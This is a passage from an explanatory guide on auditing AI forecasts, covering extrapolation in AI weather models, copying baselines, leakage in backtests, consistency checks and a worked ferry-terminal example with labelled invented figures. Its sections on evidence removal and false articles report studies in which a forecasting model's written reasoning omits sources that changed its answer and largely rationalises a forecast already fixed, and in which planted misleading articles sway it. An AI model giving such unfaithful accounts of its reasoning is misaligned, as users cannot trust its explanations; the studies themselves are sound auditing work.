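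This is limited evidence of good extrapolation, because only 28 heat cases went that far. The physics-based ensemble had forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI models' advantage came mainly from raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 actual cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18% worse than the physics-based ones. The result for cold is more convincing, because in the 203 cases of similarly extreme cold, WeatherNext 2's average error score was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

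AI forecasts still underestimate the strength of hurricanes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025, but underestimated their strongest winds for much of the forecast period. Its developers first trained it on ERA5, which underestimates hurricane winds, and then adjusted it using ECMWF's more detailed data, but its wind speeds remained closer to those in ERA5.

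These studies undermine the claim that AI models can't forecast record temperatures. They don't overturn the hurricane experiment, because none of them removed similar events from the training data. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits to extrapolation.

### Copying an earlier part of the series

A *time-series foundation model* trains on many series of numbers from different fields. A user gives it the recent values of a new series, and it continues them without further training. A much simpler method, *context parroting*, can also produce good forecasts. It finds the earlier stretch of the series that looks most like the latest values and copies what came next. A good forecast therefore does not by itself show that the model has learned how the system behaves.

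In *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025), this copying method outperformed leading foundation models at forecasting dynamical systems, which change over time according to fixed rules. The method contains no such rules, so accuracy on this task doesn't show that a model has learned them. Similarly, the transformer predicted orbits without learning Newton's law.

Suppose Damson's ferry carries these numbers of passengers, in hundreds, over ten quarters, starting in winter:

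20, 50, 80, 40, 20, 50, 80, 40, 20, 50.

The last two values are 20 and 50. The program finds the same pair a year earlier and copies the next four values. The table compares its forecast with two possible futures.

| | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied forecast | 80 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Actual, if nothing changes | 80 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Actual, if a new hotel doubles the traffic | 160 | 80 | 40 | 100 |

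The forecast is perfect until the hotel opens, and then every value is half what it should be. The program can't forecast 160, because the series has never gone above 80. The next forecast is still too low after the first 160 arrives. The closest match for 50 and 160 is the old pair 50 and 80, so the program forecasts 40 for the autumn, when the ferry will carry 80. The forecasts improve only once the doubled pattern starts to repeat.

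A foundation model that also forecasts 80 for the first summer hasn't necessarily copied anything, since nobody could predict the hotel from these numbers. The useful comparison is how quickly the model adjusts afterwards. Plain copying is also too easy to beat when a series drifts steadily upwards, a pattern that newer foundation models handle well. A fairer baseline would copy the seasonal pattern and add the drift.

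### Removing the language model

Some forecasting systems pass numerical data through a language model, in the hope that what it learned from text will help it continue the series. An *ablation* study can test whether the model helps by removing it and measuring how the results change. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ablation study of several such systems in which removing the language model left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

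The other parts of those systems were therefore enough to produce the forecasts. If such a system also wrote an explanation that mentioned consumer confidence or the weather, that would not be evidence that either had affected the numbers.

A language model could still help when it has information that isn't in the numbers. A newspaper might report Damson's hotel months before any extra passengers arrive, and a system given the article could forecast 160. Xu and colleagues see this as the main use for language models in forecasting, but they warn that text doesn't always improve accuracy. A tester can check whether it does by comparing the full system with one that lacks the language model and with one that keeps it but receives no article. The test should use events from after the model's training ended, because the training data may include the outcomes of earlier ones.

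### Three checks on a numerical forecast

These results suggest three checks for anyone who has to decide whether to trust a model outside familiar conditions.

1. **Withhold a whole range or regime.** A random split puts extreme cases in both the training data and the test data, so it can't test extrapolation. The tester should remove all events beyond a threshold, or all data from one kind of period, such as the years after the hotel opened. Similar events from elsewhere have to go too. A control model, trained after removing the same amount of ordinary data, shows whether the missing range caused the failure.
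2. **Compare the model with copying.** If copying does as well, the test gives no reason to think that the model will cope with a change in the system. The comparison should include a period in which the system did change.
3. **Score extremes separately from the average.** The tester should set the threshold from past data and count false alarms as well as missed events. It also helps to report the errors on the extreme events that actually happened, and how many separate storms or heatwaves they came from. The standard for comparison should be independent of all the models, such as measurements from weather stations.

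Someone who can't retrain the model can't carry out the first check. The best substitute is to look for recent events with no close counterpart in the training data, but there may be very few.

### Physics-based models also extrapolate

A physics-based forecast of an unprecedented storm is also an extrapolation, but it relies on laws of motion that physicists have tested in many settings besides hurricanes. The equation for hurricane winds follows from these laws and contains no maximum wind speed taken from past storms, so there is reason to expect it to hold for a stronger storm. FourCastNet's parameters come only from past weather, and when Sun and colleagues withheld strong storms from its training data, its forecasts of such storms failed.

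That reason doesn't cover every part of a physics-based model. Clouds are often too small for the model's grid, so developers approximate their effects with simplified formulas, which may work less well in extreme conditions. Physics-based models can also make consistent errors. ECMWF's ensemble missed about 40% of the heat records in Wessel and colleagues' main test, and a statistical correction based on past forecasts removed most of those misses. Confidence in the laws of motion therefore isn't enough reason to trust a particular forecast, and physics-based models need the same separate tests on extremes.

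Sometimes a learned pattern gives the better forecast. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States, and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Messori and colleagues report that, three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. They suggest that the AI models had learned how fast fronts usually move. But the AI models didn't reproduce the extreme temperature contrast across the front, which detailed physics-based models partly captured.

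Forecasters can also combine AI and physics-based models. For the July 2023 floods in North China, researchers used Pangu-Weather's forecast of the surrounding weather to drive a detailed physics-based model of the region. This extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days.

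## Auditing a language model's forecast of an event

Language models also forecast single events, such as who will win an election or whether a company will go bankrupt. The outcome reveals little about whether such a forecast was sound, because an event with a 70% probability will not happen about three times in ten. Anyone acting on the forecast therefore needs to know what it depends on.

### How good the forecasts are

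Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI systems ("bots") with professional forecasters on events that haven't happened yet. In summer 2026 they were practically level. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

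Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The result also depends on choosing good bots, since a team of all 274 was 12 points behind the professionals.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July, the institute announced its result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

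These records cover ordinary questions about whether something will happen, not conditional questions such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that the Forecasting Research Institute is working on a new test.

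### What a good record can hide

A track record is an average over many questions, and a forecaster can earn a good one without finding any evidence about the events. The easiest way is to copy other people's forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that many test questions come from websites where people have already posted forecasts. A model that finds those forecasts can match human performance just by repeating them.

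Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured how much a copied forecast is worth. They used questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The table gives Brier scores, for which lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or market price | 0.116 |
| Model with the market price | 0.103 |
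| The market price itself | 0.096 |
| Model with search | 0.085 |
| Model with search and the market price | 0.075 |

Giving the model the price seems to improve its forecasts, but the model in the second row would have done better still by repeating the price unchanged. Search helped much more. A forecast that repeats a price depends on data about the event, because traders react to news, but its agreement with the market is not further evidence that the forecast is right.

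Luck can also produce a good forecasting record. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model that has to answer many questions in 2023 about American politics in 2025. Each party has an even chance of winning the 2024 election. If the model bases every answer on one party winning, it has a 50% chance of an excellent score. A model that honestly divides its probabilities between the two outcomes will probably score lower than that.

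Finally, the track record may come from an average of many runs, while a user who asks a chatbot once gets a single run. Alur and colleagues found that single runs of their system were unstable. A run could miss a key piece of news or rely too heavily on a wrong base rate (how often similar events happen). Their full system combines several runs and then searches again to settle disagreements.

### Tests that leak the answer

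Waiting for events to happen takes months, so researchers often test models on past events and try to hide everything published later. This is difficult, and the question itself can give the answer away. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question to a model in 2025. Given the date and the fact that the researcher already has the answer, the model can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

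Searches limited to older pages can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the top results were about American politics, even though that date had no special link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One page had the wrong date. Another was old, but the search engine had apparently ranked it highly because of what happened later.

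Training data may also run past the official cutoff. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no knowledge of a 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. When researchers told it that its knowledge cutoff was November instead of October, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This doesn't prove that its training data included later text, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit and the model could have guessed the date.

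*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that, even with Google's date filter on, searches returned at least one page containing important later information for 71% of 393 questions, and a page that gave the answer outright for 41%. A model's forecasts were nearly worthless when it used pages without leaks (a Brier score of 0.24) but looked excellent when it used pages that leaked heavily (0.10).

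Alur and colleagues estimate that only about 1.65% of their search results leaked. The two figures are closer than they look, because one is a share of results and the other is a share of questions. If a model reads 50 results for a question and each has an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9835⁵⁰, or about 56%.

A leaked answer passes the tests for grounding, since it depends on data about the event and would change if the page it came from changed. But the model is then reporting the event rather than forecasting it. The outcome of a future event can't leak, so leakage matters mainly when a user relies on the model's past record. The safest records come from contests like Metaculus's, in which nobody knew the answers when the forecasters replied.

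### Removing one article at a time

Evidence removal also works for forecasts. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied it to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. The model reads a question and some news articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability that the answer is right. One question asks which court will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence.

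The researchers took 354 questions and removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 pairs of an original and a shortened prompt. They ran each prompt three times and compared the average probabilities. They also measured how similar the written reasoning was before and after the removal, using the similarity between runs of the unchanged prompt as a baseline.

If the reasoning showed what the forecast depended on, removing an article would change the reasoning more when it changed the probability more. The rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.215, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In 460 pairs, removing the article moved the probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between ordinary runs.

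The 23% figure is rough. A shift of 5 points between averages of three runs may be chance, and we shouldn't expect the reasoning to reflect a chance shift. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) repeated another small model's forecasts without changing anything, and the probabilities moved by 6 points on average. The measure of reasoning is also noisy. If removing an article had no effect on the text, about half of the pairs would still fall on the "no change" side by chance. The measure also counts shared words and letters, so it could miss a change from "likely" to "unlikely" that reverses the argument.

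Even so, the weak correlation is a good reason not to treat the written reasoning as a list of what influenced the forecast. An article that the reasoning never mentions may have changed the forecast, and the only way to find out is to rerun the forecast without it.

### What a probe adds

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer would turn out right. The best probe was no better than the model's stated probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.76 for both. But the probe's probabilities were closer to the model's actual success rate, with an average gap of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated a probability of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 75% it was right only 44% of the time. Probes also reduced the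 gap from 28.7 to 5.4 points for GLM-4.7-Flash and from 25.5 to 10.2 for GLM-4.5-Air.

A similar probe's output also shifted when the researchers changed the articles. These shifts had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the shifts in the forecast and went in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning didn't change, the direction still matched 78.5% of the time.

This probe estimates whether an answer is right, so the researchers' term "lie detector" is too strong. Its output can show a change in confidence, but not which article caused it or that the model was hiding anything. The probe's 0.565 also isn't directly comparable with the reasoning's 0.215, because the probe's figure includes a second experiment in which the researchers added false evidence.

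### Adding a false article

In that experiment, Sarfati and colleagues added one misleading article to each of 489 questions. The table shows how the model responded.

| | Reasoning mentions the article | Reasoning doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast follows the article** | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| **Forecast resists it** | 14.7% | 1.6% |

The model nearly always cited the false article in its reasoning, but it treated the article as true more than 80% of the time. A reader would have seen a clear argument with a cited source and would have had to check the source to find the mistake.

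The two experiments don't show that models hide the influence of true articles more often than that of false ones, because their methods differed. In the first, the researchers compared whole texts after removing something. In the second, another language model judged whether the text mentioned something new. A question also counted as "mentioned" even if only one of three runs cited the article.

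### Forecasts that are mostly fixed before the reasoning

The researchers then tested whether the written reasoning produced the forecast. They had a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, answer without reasoning first, and compared these answers with its usual ones.

On the main set of test questions, the model's immediate answer matched its most common answer after reasoning 67% of the time. On two sets of questions based on Al Jazeera's news coverage, the figures were 64% and 56%. The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main set. Reasoning raised accuracy on that set by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases, and the model settled on the same wrong answer in 72%.

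This finding means that the written reasoning is often a poor account of how the model reached its forecast. The articles could still have determined the forecast, because the model had already read them when it gave its immediate answer. In fact, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and only about 30% of the time when they didn't.

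The immediate answer can also suggest that evidence is missing if the model spreads its probability across many candidate answers. In the third of questions where the spread was widest, the model was right 9% of the time without reasoning and 13% with it. The articles for these questions rarely contained the right answer, so another search would probably help more than longer reasoning.

All of these models are small compared with the leading ones, and the removal and false-article tests cover only the 8-billion-parameter model. Large systems that run their own searches may rely more on their reasoning, because it determines what they read next. Applying the 23% or the 67% to them would require repeating the tests.

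### Many articles from one source

A forecast can depend on the news and still give it the wrong weight. Lu and Zhang studied this with 500 past questions from ForecastBench and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. To prevent leaks, they dated each article by when a program had collected it, because the printed dates were unreliable. They then added false articles that all supported the same wrong conclusion and counted how often a forecast crossed 50%.

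The table shows the results for one of their three forecasters, a model with 7 billion parameters, when the articles supported the answer "yes".

| What changed | Average shift in probability | Forecasts that crossed 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeat run) | 6 points, in either direction | 12% |
| Five balanced articles on the topic | +3.6 points | 30% |
| One misleading article | +13 points | 56% |
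| Five misleading articles | +21.5 points | 74% |
| Ten misleading articles | +27 points | 89% |

The first two rows are the controls. False content moved 74% of the forecasts across the line, but five balanced articles moved 30%, so the effect beyond that control is 44 percentage points.

Because the ten articles came from a single source rather than ten independent ones, together they deserved no more weight than the first alone. The model could not trace the articles to their source, but it also did not use the clues available. Its forecast shifted by practically the same amount whether the articles carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure website.

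Genuine news can have the same effect. The model's average forecast was 20% when its search found nothing and 46% when it found three to five articles, although only 15% of the events happened. News organisations tend to write about things that might happen, so the amount of coverage is a poor guide to probability. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median improved the Brier score on unaltered news from 0.250 to 0.222.

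Models forecast better when they follow the news than when they ignore it. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models forecast the same events on several dates, with access only to articles from before each date. The average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's lifetime to 0.606 in the final third. (These scores are high because most of the questions had more than two possible answers.) Forecasts made without access to the news didn't improve, so the later questions weren't simply easier. Forecasts improved most when the models recorded the most new evidence. All 12 models still did worse than the market.

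### Consistency checks

An auditor can find some errors in a forecast before the outcome is known. If a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one figure must be wrong. Someone who trusted both figures would consider 60 cents a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and the same for a bet on the Republicans. Buying both bets would cost $1.20 and return at most $1.

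*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into ten rules. The table gives four of them. P(*A*) is the probability of *A*, and P(*A* | *B*) is the probability of *A* if *B* happens.

| Rule | Ferry example |
|---|---|
| P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1 | The chances that the ferry will sail and that it won't must add up to 100%. |
| If *A* implies *B*, then P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*) | "By 1 June" can't be more likely than "by 1 July". |
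| P(*A*) × P(*B* \| *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) | If a strike has a 20% chance and would stop the ferry half the time, "a strike that stops the ferry" has a 10% chance. |
| P(*A*) = P(*A* \| *B*) × P(*B*) + P(*A* \| not *B*) × P(not *B*) | The overall chance must be the weighted average of the chances with and without a strike. |

The tester asks each question in a new conversation, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. Small mismatches are normal because answers vary between runs. To measure a mismatch, Paleka and colleagues calculate the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the model. For an event with probability *x* and its opposite with probability *y*, it is

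−2 ln(√(*x*(1 − *y*)) + √((1 − *x*)*y*)).

This is 0 when *x* and *y* add up to 1. For 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, which the researchers use as the limit for passing. For 89% and 1%, which also miss 100% by 10 points, it is about 0.057. The same gap counts for more near 0% or 100%, since 1% and 11% are very different probabilities.

Models that were more consistent also tended to forecast better. For some rules about conditional probabilities, the correlation with the Brier score was above 0.9, while consistency on other rules hardly predicted accuracy. But correcting a model's answers to make them consistent didn't make its forecasts more accurate, or more consistent with rules that weren't used in the correction.

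Consistency concerns only how the answers fit together, so a model that gives every event and its opposite 50% passes the first rule without knowing anything. The regular Venus omens are also highly consistent, but their long gap is four weeks too long. Although a failed check shows that something is wrong, a passed one is weak evidence that the forecast is right and no evidence of what it is based on.

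### When a base rate is enough

If removing every document hardly changes a forecast, the model may be using a base rate. Such a forecast is extrapolation because it uses no news about the case, but it can still be the best one available.

The event happened in 15% of Lu and Zhang's questions, so a forecaster who answered 15% every time would score 0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15², or about 0.127. That is lower, and therefore better, than the score of every model they tested, with or without news, which ranged from 0.159 to 0.250. The comparison slightly favors the base rate, because the researchers calculated it from the same questions and no forecaster could have known the exact figure in advance.

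The models had useful information about individual events. With the news, they gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't about 72% to 75% of the time, while a constant forecast gives both the same probability. But their probabilities were far too high on average, which hurt their scores more than this information helped. The market price was informative about individual events and about right on average, and it scored 0.074.

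A base rate deserves trust if it has predicted later cases, not just described past ones, and if the new case belongs to the class the rate describes. For example, a rate for ferry terminals in calm harbours may fail for a terminal on an exposed coast.

Forecasts of AI progress can be too low when the second condition fails. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Earlier years were a poor guide to 2026 because AI systems had been much weaker, but a forecaster who counted those years, in which AI had solved none of the problems, would have found a low figure reasonable. Alexander gives the 5% as an example of how top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

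Most cases belong to several classes with different rates. The best choice is usually the narrowest class that still has enough cases for a reliable estimate. The forecaster should choose it before seeing which rate supports the answer they want.

### An audit with numbers

Suppose it is 1 April, and a model gives an 80% chance that Damson's new ferry terminal will open by 1 July, as planned. The model has read three documents: a notice from the harbour authority that building work is complete, a newspaper article that repeats the notice, and an advertisement for terminal staff to start in June. Its explanation mentions the finished building work and "strong local demand", which is not in any of the documents. It doesn't mention the advertisement.

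The tester runs each version of the prompt 20 times. All the figures here are invented.

| Prompt | Average forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80% | – |
| Unchanged, second batch | 78% | −2 |
| Irrelevant article added | 81% | +1 |
| Notice removed | 77% | −3 |
| Newspaper article removed | 79% | −1 |
| Advertisement removed | 71% | −9 |
| Notice and newspaper article removed | 57% | −23 |
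| All three removed | 45% | −35 |
| "Complete" changed to "six months behind" in both reports | 24% | −56 |

Single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, so the difference between two averages of 20 runs each has a standard error of 6 × √(2/20), or about 2 points. A change of up to 4 points could therefore be chance.

Removing only the notice or only the article has no clear effect on the forecast, because each repeats the other. Removing both lowers the forecast by 23 points. The advertisement also affects the forecast, although the explanation leaves it out.

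The model still gives 45% with all sources removed. This part of the forecast comes from its training, perhaps from a general estimate of how often such projects open on time.

Reversing the key fact in the reports lowers the forecast to 24%, well below the 45% without documents. The model is therefore responding to what the reports claim, not just to their presence.

**Consistency.** Asked whether the terminal will still be closed on 1 July, the model gives 28%. The two answers add up to 108%, for which the formula gives 0.009, just within the limit. A second check goes worse. The model puts the chance that the safety inspector will approve the terminal by 15 June at 70%. It gives an 85% chance of opening on time if that happens and 30% if it doesn't. The overall chance should then be

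0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 68.5%,

which is 11.5 points below the 80% it gave directly.

**Base rate.** The tester finds records showing the state of 200 similar terminals three months before their planned openings. Of these, 80 (40%) opened on time. Building work was already complete at 60 of the 200, and 39 of those 60 (65%) opened on time. With only 60 cases, the standard error of the 65% figure is about 6 percentage points.

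The narrower class fits Damson better. Going from 65% to 80% means raising the odds from 1.86 to 4, which the advertisement would justify only if such advertisements were about 2.2 times as common before on-time openings as before late ones. That seems doubtful, because a company hires staff for the planned date whether or not the terminal then opens on time.

The forecast rests on evidence about Damson, mainly one announcement by the harbour authority. It responds to that evidence in the right direction, but 80% is too high. A figure between 65% and 70% is easier to defend. Before relying on the forecast, the user should confirm that the building work is complete, since a false announcement would have produced the same results in every row of the table.

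Several of these checks aren't independent. The removal and reversal tests all use the same model and the same three documents, so they show what the forecast depends on but not whether the documents are true. The consistency checks also use the same model, so an error that affects all its answers equally can pass them. The 45% without documents is close to the general base rate of 40%, but this may be because the model's training text included some of the same terminals. The 65% already takes the finished building work into account, so raising it again because of the notice would count the same fact twice. The base rate is the only check here that doesn't depend on the model, provided the tester takes it from the records, not from the model.
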